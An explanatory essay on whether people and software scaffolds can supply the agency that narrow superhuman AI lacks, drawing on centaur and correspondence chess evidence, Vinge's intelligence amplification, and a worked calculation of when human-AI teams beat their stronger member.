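# Combining narrow superhuman AI with human partners and software scaffolds

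## What a narrow superhuman system lacks and who could supply it

A chess engine takes a chess position and returns a move. The strongest engines beat every human player, but none of them can decide to enter a tournament or prepare for a particular opponent, and an engine can misjudge a position for a hundred moves in a row. People and other software have to cover for these gaps. Other AI systems also outperform everyone at one task and need help with nearly everything around it. Since 1960 researchers have asked, in various forms, whether people or surrounding software can supply what such systems lack. If they can, a combination might perform at a superhuman level over a wide range of work before anyone builds a single machine that does.

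Part of the engine's dependence is by design. *UCI (=universal chess interface)* by Meyer-Kahlen sets out a widely used standard, which he designed with Rudolf Huber, for communication between an engine and the program that draws the board. Under the standard, an engine must not calculate until it receives the command "go", and it must not play its chosen move, even on its own internal board, until the board program tells it to. The board program sends the position and the time left on the clocks. By default it also manages the opening book, a stored library of first moves, so a player's preparation for a particular opponent is kept outside the engine. The engine can send back its name, its settings, progress reports and a best move. The original standard has no message for requesting a game and no field for the opponent's name.

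The misjudged positions, which no rule of the interface explains, are usually fortresses, in which one side has far more material but cannot break through. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which the engine Leela Chess Zero built a fortress out of a lost position against another engine, Stockfish. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still scored the game at +7, and its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, although the game ended in a draw. A score of +3 corresponds to a winning chance of over 99 per cent. Monroe and Chalmers's neural network gave a draw in the same position a probability of 76 per cent, so the weakness is specific to one kind of engine. *Diversifying AI* (2023) reports that Stockfish also failed to recognise some variants of the Penrose position as draws. In that position, a king and four pawns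 hold out behind a locked pawn chain against a queen, two rooks and three bishops.

*Narrow* AI performs well in one domain or on one kind of task but cannot apply that ability elsewhere. *Superhuman* means better than the best human at a stated task under stated conditions, and the task can be small. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's shape from its amino-acid sequence, as superhuman at that prediction, and notes that computers have long outperformed people at floating-point arithmetic. *Agency* covers the functions that turn an ability into results: choosing goals, planning, selecting among options, acting, checking and correcting. A *scaffold*, which some writers call a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, a control loop and checks. A *combined system* has two or more parts (people,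 models, ordinary software) whose joint output counts as one performance. A chess grandmaster using an engine is a combined system, and so is a language model running in a scaffold with no person involved.

### The functions that make up agency

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give good reason to distinguish being narrow from lacking agency. They grade AI systems on autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect its surroundings, and how consequential those surroundings are), goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, gets their lowest grade above zero for generality. On autonomy it gets the same middle grade as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with access to tools, because it evaluates and plays its moves without human oversight. Waymo's self-driving car is nearly as narrow as AlphaGo but scores higher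 than both systems on autonomy. AlphaGo still depends on people to start and end its games, and it cannot form a goal outside Go.

So it helps to take agency apart and ask of each function who could provide it.

| Function | Example in chess | Could a person supply it? | Could a program supply it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing goals | Deciding to enter a tournament | Yes | It can hold a goal that someone sets; choosing well among goals takes broad knowledge |
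| Planning | Preparing openings for one opponent | Yes | Ordinary software can follow a fixed routine; an open-ended project needs a more general planner |
| Selecting | Picking one of several lines the engine offers | Yes, if the person can tell good from bad | Yes, where a reliable score ranks the options |
| Acting | Making the move and pressing the clock | Yes, at human speed | Yes in software; physical work needs a robot |
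| Checking | Noticing that a +7 score is not turning into a win | Sometimes | Yes, where a usable test exists |
| Correcting | Searching again with different settings | Yes | Yes, if the failed check points to a remedy |

Fortresses show that an outsider can check and correct a chess engine without playing better chess than it does. In *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, Guid and Bratko (2012) reasoned that an engine's score should climb as it searches deeper in a winning position, because the win comes nearer, but should stay high and stop changing in a fortress. They ran two leading engines of the day, Rybka and Houdini, at search depths from 2 to 20 half-moves on twelve positions that the chess trainer Mark Dvoretsky had classed as fortresses. In all twelve, the scores went practically flat. A person watching the scores or a short script could apply this test.

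The sample of twelve hand-picked positions is small, and a flat score can also mislead. In one position that looks like a fortress, White can win by sacrificing two pawns. With its default settings, Rybka did not select the sacrifice even at a depth of 30 half-moves. When Guid and Bratko made it return an exact score for every legal move, the sacrifice ranked first once the search reached a depth of 17. The engine could find the move, but someone outside it had to suspect a problem and change how it searched, which made the search much slower.

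The table leaves out the extra work that filling a gap can create. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) had already divided automation in general in a similar way, into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They warned that automation changes what the human operator does and can impose new demands for coordination. A person who takes over selection from a chess engine has to read the engine's output, make sense of it and respond before the clock runs out, none of which was necessary when the engine played alone. Filling a gap therefore may not improve the result, even when the new part does its own job well.

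### Vinge's case for amplifying people

In March 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave a paper at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four routes by which technology might produce intelligence greater than ours:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
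- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as one superhuman entity;
- interfaces so close that one could reasonably consider the users themselves superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Every route except the biological one depended largely on better hardware. Vinge concluded from the hardware trend that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

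Vinge argued that networks and interfaces deserved as much attention as the awake computer most people had in mind when they thought about superhuman intelligence. He called this approach intelligence amplification, and thought it "a much easier road to the achievement of superhumanity than pure AI" because the hardest development problems are already solved in human beings. Building on a working mind ought to be easier than finding out what a mind is and then constructing one. As evidence, he remarked that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also offered two analogies from biology, life beginning as an adjunct to crystals and mutualism between species, but described this precedent as conjectural.

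Only half of the argument has held up. Developers have since built broadly capable language models without first working out what people are, so pure AI did not need the step that had made it look so hard. The other half of the comparison, that a person already has the functions a machine lacks, still stands. How well the person and the machine will work together is a separate question, and Parasuraman and colleagues' warning applies to it.

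Vinge proposed finding out by letting human-computer teams enter at least some chess tournaments. Chess programs in 1993 already played better than almost all humans, and he asked how much work had gone into letting a human use that power "to get something even better". He expected admitting teams to do for amplification what admitting computers had done for AI. Freestyle chess tournaments were later roughly that experiment. He also asked for decision-support software in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user, which in effect puts the person in charge of planning and selection.

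In 1993 Vinge admitted that he could not show that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than the alternatives, as he had hoped it would be. Vinge (2005) told a conference that it might at least let researchers keep up as events accelerated. He accepted his friend Mike Gannis's objection that amplified humans would bring millions of years of evolved aggression with them, while a machine designed from scratch need not have it.

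The idea of such a partnership was decades old by then. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) expected people to set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results while computers did the routine work. He thought this interim might last 10 years or 500 before machines outdid the brain at most of its functions. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) treated a person and their tools as a single system of interacting parts. He used the term "executive capability" for the planning, selecting and supervising that direct the other parts.

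### A weak and a strong version of the thesis

The testable form of the thesis is that a combination can be superhuman on a broad task even if no part of it is both superhuman and general. For example, a person is general and a chess engine is superhuman at chess, so the pair could in principle be both. In practice, the general part has to decide what to ask, understand the answers and know when to distrust them. If it does this badly, the combination may perform worse than the engine would alone.

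The weak version of the thesis, that a combination can be superhuman in one field, is interesting when two conditions hold. The field must be broad enough to include choosing problems and judging answers, as mathematics and chemistry are, and the combination must do better than its best machine working alone. Without these conditions the claim is trivial, since anyone with a calculator can do long division better than any unaided human.

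The strong version holds that a combination can be superhuman across most of the work that people do. That bar is close to the one *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets for artificial superintelligence, which requires superhuman ability across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and so excludes AlphaFold and AlphaGo. A large collection of single-field successes would not reach it automatically. Real projects cross fields, and some part of the system must recognise what kind of problem it faces and send it to the right place. (Vinge's "weak" and "strong" superhumanity mark a different contrast, between a human-like mind running very fast and a mind of a better kind.)

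Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, defend a claim close to the strong version. They propose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it and pass tasks to whichever agent has the right skill or tool. In one of their examples, one agent directs work on a financial report, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth writes code to analyse them. This hypothetical case is not very demanding, because a single well-equipped agent could now plausibly do all four jobs. Their proposed test for a real patchwork is stricter, requiring the network to routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, over enough kinds of thinking to count as general.

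This test is harder to apply when people take part. Tomašev and colleagues concede that human participation arguably trivialises the notion, because AGI or even superintelligence may be easy to achieve with a human in the loop. They respond by looking at who directs whom. If the agents set the objectives, coordinate the work, and go to people only for specialised or physical tasks, the collective still qualifies in a weaker sense. When a chess player uses an engine, the roles are reversed, because the person chooses the aims and the engine does the narrow part. Either arrangement could beat every unaided human, but the chess pair's success would not be evidence that AI can supply agency.

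### The position in December 2026

The leading models of December 2026 can start a project by themselves, which Vinge's chess programs and Licklider's computers could not do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the usual design as a large language model inside a harness and scaffold, running in a loop that lets it work in several steps, try different strategies and adapt to the outcomes. Chess engines and self-driving cars also have loops of this sort, but language-model agents differ from them in being general-purpose.

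Scaffolding changes the table of functions considerably. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it helps agents make plans, remember important details and pursue goals with much less human oversight or assistance. The change has also been quick. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could complete software tasks that would take a person less than three hours. A year later, the leading models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

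The assumption that the parts are purely narrow therefore holds less well than it did, but it still holds in part. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* still finds "jagged" abilities, high in some domains and lower in others, and *From AGI to ASI* describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. Chess engines and AlphaFold remain narrow, and a general model can use such programs as tools. In many jobs, the model now does the planning and acting that once required a person or a hand-written program. Users still often specify the goal, and a person or a reliable test still has to establish whether the answer is right.

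## Human partners and chess engines since 1998

In June 1998 Garry Kasparov, the leading player of the day, and Veselin Topalov played a six-game match in León, Spain, each with a computer running a chess engine. Kasparov had devised the format, called Advanced Chess, after losing to IBM's Deep Blue the year before. He hoped it would produce the best chess anyone had yet played. A month before León he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess, but with engines the two drew 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) explained that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. He admitted that the games were far from perfect, since neither player had much time to consult the engine.

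Ten games is a small sample, but the results are consistent with an engine helping the weaker calculator more. They don't show whether a person with an engine plays better than the engine alone, because no engine played without a human partner in León.

Freestyle tournaments made that comparison possible. Entrants could consult any engine, database, book or friend, or let an engine play by itself. Players used the word *centaur* for an entry in which a person chose the moves. From 2005 to 2008 the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight freestyle tournaments, which the German magazine Computerschach & Spiele (CSS) ran on the Playchess server.

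### The eight PAL/CSS tournaments

An anonymous team called ZackS won the first event, in June 2005, and some spectators suspected that Kasparov was behind it. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the players as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with three ordinary computers. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov 2.5–1.5, although he also had engines, as well as a colleague rated above 2600. ChessBase put Cramton's US rating at 1685 and Stephen's at 1398 (1381 in its longer report three days later). Without computers, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent should expect to score less than one point in a hundred games.

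Two versions of Hydra, a chess machine with special-purpose hardware, failed to reach the quarter-finals of the 2005 Freestyle tournament. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), a 16-processor version entered as Zor_Champ played without human involvement and scored 3.5 out of 8. A 32-processor version, which its team had installed two days earlier and not fully tested, played with some human intervention and scored 4. ZackS scored 6.5 in the same stage. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers, and ChessBase concluded in *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess-playing entity on the planet. ZackS, a team of two amateurs, won the tournament four days later.

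Engines did much better in the second event, in 2006, when the organisers cut the thinking time from 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move to 45 minutes plus 5 seconds. Arno Nickel, the tournament organiser and a grandmaster of correspondence chess, reported in *Freestyle tournament* (2006) that 24 of the 146 entrants let an engine play throughout, nearly 100 were centaurs and 25 switched between the two. The engine Rybka, running unaided on an ordinary PC, won the main stage with 7.5 out of 8. Four engines and four centaurs reached the final, or roughly one in six of the engine-only entries and one in 25 of the centaurs. Nickel suspected that the shorter thinking time had hurt the centaurs, since even a grandmaster needs time to settle on a plan. The organisers restored the longer time for the third event. Three unaided Rybkas still reached the tie-breaks and were eliminated there, though ChessBase,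 in *Who will be the next Freestyle Champion*, considered a different outcome equally possible.

Zorchamp won the second final, again using Hydra, now on 64 processors. It is not quite clear how much a person took part. Nickel's count of four engines among the finalists is correct only if Hydra is one of them, and the same entrant had used no human help in 2005. A later summary in *Brilliancy in computer assisted chess* (Nickel, 2006) credits a "team" that was "driven by the program Hydra". Neither account mentions a person choosing a move, so Hydra probably won the tournament more or less by itself, with people running the machine and preparing its openings.

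| Event | Winner | Who chose the moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First, 2005 | ZackS | Two amateurs, with several engines |
| Second, 2006 | Zorchamp | Probably Hydra alone |
| Third, 2006 | Rajlich team | A team led by Vasik Rajlich, the author of Rybka |
| Fourth, 2006 | Xakru | A two-man team with engines |
| Fifth, 2007 | Flying Saucers | Dagh Nielsen of Denmark, with engines |
| Sixth, 2007 | Rajlich team | Vasik and Iweta Rajlich, with engines |
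| Seventh, 2007 | Ibermax | Anson Williams of England, with engines |
| Eighth, 2008 | Ultima | Eros Riccio of Italy, with engines |

Centaurs won seven of the eight titles, but chance alone would have given them six or seven if engine-only entries made up about a sixth of every field, as they did in the second event. The sixth event is more informative. A 32-processor machine called Mission Control, playing on its own, came first of 112 participants in a qualifying stage (Nickel, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*) but sixth of ten in the final (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). Reviewing the whole series in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) found that centaurs had a larger advantage in round-robin events, such as the finals, than in open stages where players learned their pairings at short notice. In a round robin, teams know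 their opponents in advance and can prepare for them.

### What the person did

Preparing for a particular opponent was a large part of the work. In their first game against Dobrov, Cramton and Stephen had faced a move order in the Sicilian Defence that they had no good answer to. For the third game they switched to the Sozin, a line Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005) prints their notes. Their preparation lasted until their 18th move as White and included an advance on move 16 that Stephen had found in a correspondence game several months earlier. By then, the seconds added for each move had left them with two minutes more than they started with, while Dobrov had about 54 of his 60 minutes left. They also had the better position.

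Once the game left their preparation, the pair drew up a short list of candidate moves, usually three or fewer, based on their own experience or on agreement between the engines. Each partner then explored different lines on a different computer. When one of them found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the scores of two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They did not always take the engines' first choice. On move 23 against Dobrov, nearly every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first. They played a queen move instead, because it forced Black to misplace his queen before he could carry out what they thought was his only sensible plan, advancing his centre pawns. A few moves later Fritz still rated Black's position slightly better, but by move 34 almost any engine showed a forced win for White.

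Some of the skill was in using the hardware well. ChessBase's *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru dammit* describes how one finalist in the fourth event ran two copies of Rybka. One copy, on a fast borrowed machine, searched for only the single best line so that it could look deeper. The other, on his own slower machine, ranked the best two, three or four moves so that he could see how many alternatives were worth checking. An engine playing alone would have had to use just one of these modes.

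Disagreement between engines was a reason to examine a position more closely, and people sometimes missed it. Nickel describes a 2014 game between two centaurs in which Erdogan Günes, playing Black, had a winning queen check. Several engines scored the move as level, and Günes trusted them and exchanged pieces into a drawn ending. His opponent, William Fuller, was running a different engine, Komodo, at the time and saw from its analysis how strong the check was. The check worked because of a rook sacrifice whose benefit appeared only about ten moves later. When Nickel later tested the position, Stockfish needed three minutes to find the check, and Houdini needed 80 minutes before its score moved slightly in Black's favour. A person who knew which engine to believe could have won the game without calculating any of this unaided.

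People most valued the human partner's ability to make plans that paid off beyond the depth an engine could search. In the 2005 quarter-finals, the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev played an engine running unaided on a four-processor server. On move 17 the engine advanced a pawn, which fixed two of its pawns on squares of the same colour as its bishop. A bishop blocked by its own pawns is a minor weakness while queens and rooks are on the board, but it can lose an ending. Kosyrev exchanged the other pieces, reached that ending on move 40 and won seven moves later. ChessBase's commentator could only guess that Kosyrev had foreseen this ending at move 17.

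All this took time and allowed new kinds of mistakes. Nickel lists operating mistakes, misread output and the effort of coordinating several helpers. An engine playing alone can analyse during its opponent's turn and reply at once if it has predicted the move. In one quarter-final game, ZackS had a strong position against an opponent who was short of time. After what they called "a little arguing", they missed the best continuation, and the game soon became level.

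### Kasparov's conclusion about process

Kasparov drew an often-quoted conclusion from the 2005 event. He wrote that a weak human with a machine and a "better process" was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. De Cremer and Kasparov (2021) repeated this conclusion in the *Harvard Business Review* as advice on working with AI.

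One tournament is weak evidence for a general rule. ZackS never won another event, and ChessBase reported in 2006 that the team had tried "again and again" to repeat its success. But the team came back strongly in the final of the fifth event, where it was chasing Nielsen in the eighth round, according to Nickel's *Freestyle Chess*, so its first win was probably not pure luck. The term "process" in the formula is also vague enough to cover any win by a low-rated player.

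"Weak human" also misdescribes the pair. Stephen, a statistician by training, told ChessBase that his main qualification was having played over 10,000 engine games on the Playchess server. The two knew how each engine judged particular kinds of position, and they had large databases and a well-tested set of openings. They were weak at playing chess without a computer, which the tournament did not require of anyone. The formula is more accurate if it is read to mean that skill at unaided chess was a poor guide to skill at running engines.

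Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, support this reading with broader data. They compared results in ordinary, centaur and engine chess to find which abilities still gave players an edge. Engines substituted for traditional human skills, so being good at ordinary chess no longer brought the advantage it once had. However, working with engines made new abilities useful, and people still differed in those. This evidence is suggestive, since players chose which kind of tournament to enter. It also concerns who wins among people with engines, so a centaur could have a lasting advantage over other centaurs and still be no better than an engine playing alone.

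### Regan's comparison of the moves

Tournament results depend on pairings, colours and luck. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, instead measured the quality of the moves. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (Regan, 2013), he used the engine Stockfish 4 to analyse games from freestyle events, computer tournaments and correspondence championships. His data covered 4,374 performances of at least 100 moves each, including 850 from the PAL/CSS tournaments. An earlier version of the study used Rybka 3 to evaluate the moves, which was awkward because many freestyle teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka. When those tournaments were played, Stockfish did not yet exist, though its ancestor Glaurung did.

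Regan's main comparison was between the 850 freestyle performances and 849 computer performances from the same years. Half of the computer performances came from international computer competitions and half from CEGT, a group that runs long matches between engines. If the two sides had been equally good, each would have taken about half of the top places.

| Measure | What Regan computed | Freestyle against computers, 2005–2008 |
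| --- | --- | --- |
| Move matching | Share of moves that were also Stockfish's first choice | 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50, 85 of the top 100 |
| Raw error | Average loss per move, by Stockfish's scores | Not quite half of the top places |
| Scaled error | The same loss, scaled to how uneven the position was | Not quite half of the top places |

The move-matching result is lopsided, but it measures agreement with Stockfish, which only partly reflects the quality of play. If two moves are equally good, choosing the one Stockfish ranked second counts as a miss. A team that plays the moves several engines agree on will also tend to match another engine's choices, which could raise its matching score without improving its play.

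Average error is a better measure because it distinguishes a harmless second choice from a blunder, but it relies on Stockfish's evaluations to identify errors. Regan had Stockfish search 19 half-moves deep, which rarely took more than 20 seconds a move, far less time than the players had. He compares this to a net that can still measure the density of particles in water although most of them slip through the holes. That is reasonable for the general standard of play, but a good move whose point lies beyond Stockfish's search can register as a mistake. The measure is therefore least reliable for rare deep plans, which centaur players claimed as their own contribution.

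People make larger errors when they are already well ahead or behind, and engines do too, to a slightly lesser degree. Scaling the error corrects for this, so that a player with many one-sided games doesn't look careless. For the same reason, Regan excluded positions in which either side led by more than three pawns.

The computers also had more time. Regan attributes the freestyle teams' poorer results on the error measures to the CEGT engines, which did much better on those measures than the other computer entries. In a 60-move game, those engines had three hours each, while a freestyle team had between 50 minutes and two hours, depending on the event. Given that difference, the teams' near-parity is quite respectable.

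If the freestyle teams did match Stockfish more often without a lower average error, their errors must have been larger on the moves where they departed from it. Occasional large errors would fit Nickel's list of human mistakes, but lists of top performances cannot establish this because they leave out everyone in the middle of the field. Regan's data also cannot isolate what the people added. He used all the PAL/CSS tournaments, which included engines playing alone, so some of the 85 places may belong to entries in which no person chose a move.

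### A small lead in 2014, none in 2017

In his 2013 book *Average Is Over*, the economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle teams as a model for work in the future. By the end of that year, he and others found it hard to see any major advantage for centaurs over engines alone.

In the next large tournament, the Freestyle Battle of 2014, thirty invited entrants played each other once, with 90 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. Before each round, they could choose whether to play as a centaur or leave the game to an engine. In the first 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs played unaided engines 96 times. Nickel reports that the centaurs won 24 of these games, drew 59 and lost 13, scoring 55.7 per cent of the points. If the games are treated as independent, the 95 per cent range is from just under 50 to about 62 per cent, so the lead could be chance, though it probably was not. The centaurs also had White more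 often. They scored 65 per cent with White and 44 per cent with Black, which would average 54 per cent if the colours had been even.

Twenty of the 24 centaur wins came with White, and Nickel inferred that centaurs gained their advantage mainly by exploiting good openings and had almost none without them. The opponents' equipment also mattered. Two participants from Abu Dhabi ran a private engine called Cryptic on powerful hardware, and it scored evenly against centaurs, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws. The centaurs' whole lead came against the other engines, which some entrants had used only because they were busy that evening.

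A four-person team playing as Intagrand won the tournament with 20.5 points, one more than Alvin Alcala of the Philippines, according to the final table in The Week in Chess's *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). Alcala played alone (Ang, 2014, *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*), so having three more people gave Intagrand at most a one-point advantage.

In 2017 an engine entry named Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament with a $20,000 prize fund. The best centaur, a German player using the name Thomas A. Anderson, came third. That year Kasparov told Cowen in an interview that he was still confident a centaur with the right operator could outperform the best engines. He did not think people could do so on their own. Collins, in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, quotes the prediction in Kasparov's 2017 book that machines will be better than humans at chess "for the rest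 of human history". The tournament does not refute Kasparov's claim about centaurs, because the right operator may not have entered, but it does count against the expectation that centaurs would keep a clear advantage at these speeds.

### A rook move the engines missed

Correspondence chess gives the human partner the best chance, because players may spend days on a move and use engines freely. Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship in 2022, has described how he used to beat opponents who had the same software. One example in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) is his game against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, which began with the Sveshnikov variation of the Sicilian Defence.

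After 20 moves the players reached a position that a 2014 opening book discussed at length. The book's only suggestion for White was to castle, which leads to an ending with queens and opposite-coloured bishops in which White is a pawn up. Engines of the time favoured this ending because of the extra pawn. Edwards judged it a dead draw, because White's bishop could never attack the dark squares and Black could set up a permanent blockade on them. The engines' misjudgement resembles Stockfish's trouble with fortresses.

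Edwards instead moved a rook to b5 and offered to exchange it. He wanted to reach an ending that still had opposite-coloured bishops but left each player a rook, because he believed the blockade would not hold there. The game went as follows.

1. Black took the rook and White recaptured with a pawn. No black pawn could now stop that pawn on its way to promotion.
2. Each side won a pawn, and by move 32 the queens were off the board. Material was exactly equal, with a rook, a bishop and five pawns each.
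3. White's king walked to the queen's side and helped to tie Black down. On move 51 Black's king stepped in front of the passed pawn to block it.
4. That left the other side of the board short of defenders. White's king came back through d5, e6 and f7, light squares that Black's bishop could not guard.
5. On move 66 White's king took the pawn on h5 and put White a pawn ahead. Black resigned on move 77.

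The first material gain came 45 moves, or about 90 half-moves, after the rook move, while engines of that period typically searched a few dozen half-moves ahead. An engine can still play such a move if its evaluation rates the ending as favourable, but one that mainly counts pawns will castle. Edwards did not need to calculate that far, but he had to know which kinds of ending can be held and then work hard to confirm it.

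The example is limited because it is Edwards's own account of a game he won, he gives no engine scores for the rook move, and Black may have had better defences. The gap he describes in the engines seems to have been real, but it has since narrowed. Engines that evaluate positions with neural networks now detect much of what people once had to supply. When Edwards checked his old correspondence games with them, he found serious errors in almost all of the games.

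### What near-universal draws can show

In the 5th correspondence world championship, decades before strong engines, Hans Berliner finished with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards took the 32nd title with two wins and 14 draws. One win came from an opponent's error in registering a move, and the other was against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) found one decisive game among the tournament's other 120 that didn't result from such an error or forfeit. Draws had also become more common in freestyle chess, though time limits varied. They made up 37 per cent of the main stage of the second PAL/CSS event in 2006 and about 67 per cent of the 2014 games that Nickel counted, rising to 72.5 per cent when both players were centaurs.

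The draws alone do not show that the human partner no longer adds anything. A chess game has only three results, and a position can be somewhat worse without being lost. Suppose a person's advice prevents one small error in every game. The advice changes the result only if that error, together with any others, would have turned a drawn position into a lost one. This almost never happens when both sides have strong engines, so the advice can improve the moves without changing the score.

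A simpler objection is that every player in a correspondence final may use engines, so the results only compare people who have engines with each other. If each person added a great deal, but about the same amount, the games would still end in draws. In a US Chess forum thread about Edwards's title (2022), Alex Relyea argued that engine play is not much better after ten hours than after ten minutes, while human play can be. A correspondence final cannot test this, because every player has both an engine and that much time.

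Edwards's game against Sergey Osipov in the same championship shows how a player might have an advantage but not win. Edwards, playing White, planned to induce Black to advance a pawn on the b-file step by step to b3, after which he expected to break through on the other side. The pawn reached b5 only on move 71. Edwards believed he could force it to advance again, but only by manoeuvring for more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and a player can claim a draw after 50 such moves. He tried something else, and the game was drawn on move 119. If Edwards was right, he had found a plan that the engines had not, but the 50-move rule prevented him from carrying it out. He may equally have been wrong, since nobody has shown that the plan would have won.

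The same problem applies to the engines' remaining blind spots. Stockfish still wrongly evaluated some fortresses in 2024, and a person could notice the error. But recognizing that a position is drawn does not make it winnable. It gains half a point only if the person recognizes the fortress early enough to steer the engine towards a better line, or to reach the fortress when losing.

A fairer test would start games from positions in which one side is already close to winning, so that a small difference in skill can change the result. The Top Chess Engine Championship already uses unbalanced openings to get decisive games between engines. The same method could be used to test an engine playing alone against an identical engine with a human partner, with each side playing every opening as both colours. None of the freestyle tournaments was set up this way. The 2014 and 2017 events did let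 engines play alone against centaurs, and the results suggest that, with an hour or two per player, human partners went from helping slightly to not helping at all within about three years. It is unclear whether human partners still help in correspondence play, where they have days to think, but any remaining advantage is now too small to win many games.

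## When a human-AI team beats its stronger member

The freestyle tournaments compared a person using an engine with an engine playing alone. Researchers in other fields make the same comparison between a human-AI team and its members. They speak of *complementarity* when the team does better than both. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it for a set of questions with known answers. If L stands for the error that each party makes on the set, the team achieves complementarity when

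L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}

The team has to make less error than the better of its two members, and a tie does not count.

It is much easier for a team to beat the human alone than to beat its stronger member. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls this weaker result human augmentation. It matters where the law or professional ethics requires a person to decide, but a person who copies the AI's answers will achieve it whenever the AI is the better of the two. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned physicians to diagnose rare diseases with internet search alone or with search plus a specialised language model. The model raised the physicians' accuracy by 21.44 percentage points, a large benefit, but this comparison cannot show whether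 the model alone would have done better still. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits for teams but that they defined effectiveness inconsistently, so a reported benefit may not mean that the team beat its stronger member.

Complementarity is also different from superhuman performance. Two poor performers can do better together than either does alone and still perform poorly, as Ferrario and colleagues point out. A team can beat every unaided person yet do worse than its own AI working alone. The weak version of the thesis requires a team that beats both the best human and the best machine working alone.

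### A worked example

Suppose a person and an AI answer a long list of yes-or-no questions. The AI is right 90 per cent of the time and the person 70 per cent. Their errors are independent, so the person is just as likely to be wrong when the AI is right as when it is wrong.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | 63% | 27% |
| AI wrong | 7% | 3% |

The person sees both answers and makes the final decision. If the team always gives the shared answer when its members agree, it can do better than its stronger member only on the 34 per cent of questions where they disagree. A person who settled every disagreement correctly would bring the team's accuracy to 97 per cent.

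Let w be the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person overrides when they disagree, and r the share of its right answers that the person overrides. The team's accuracy, in per cent, is then

63 + 7w + 27(1 − r) = 90 + 7w − 27r

The team beats the AI only if 7w is greater than 27r, where w and r are the rates at which the person overrides the AI's wrong and right answers when the two disagree. The person must therefore override wrong answers at more than about 3.9 times the rate of right ones. Someone who overrides the AI in a random half of disagreements gets 80 per cent of answers right, compared with 70 per cent for the person alone and 90 per cent for the AI.

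Fairly good judgment may not be enough to beat the AI. A person who overrides 60 per cent of the wrong answers and only 20 per cent of the right ones brings the team to 88.8 per cent, still below the AI alone. Overriding 80 per cent of the wrong answers and the same 20 per cent of the right ones brings it to 90.2 per cent. Improving on the AI is difficult because it is right in 27 of every 34 disagreements. A person who disagrees with it starts with about a one-in-five chance of being right, and should override it only if something about the case raises that chance above a half.

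If errors are independent, the required ratio is the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's odds. In the example, these odds are 9 to 1 and 7 to 3, so the ratio is about 3.9. If the AI improved to 99 per cent and the person stayed at 70, the ratio would rise to about 42, and even perfect judgment could add only 0.7 of a percentage point.

### Shared errors and knowing when one is right

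Independent errors are a generous assumption, because people and models often find the same questions hard. Suppose both are wrong on 7 per cent of the questions instead of 3, with their overall accuracies unchanged. The person alone is then right on 3 per cent of the questions, and the AI alone on 23 per cent. The required ratio almost doubles, to 7.7, and the ceiling falls to 93 per cent. If the person is wrong wherever the AI is wrong, choosing between their answers cannot improve on the AI. In this example, that happens at an error correlation of only about 0.51, because the person also makes many errors that the AI does not.

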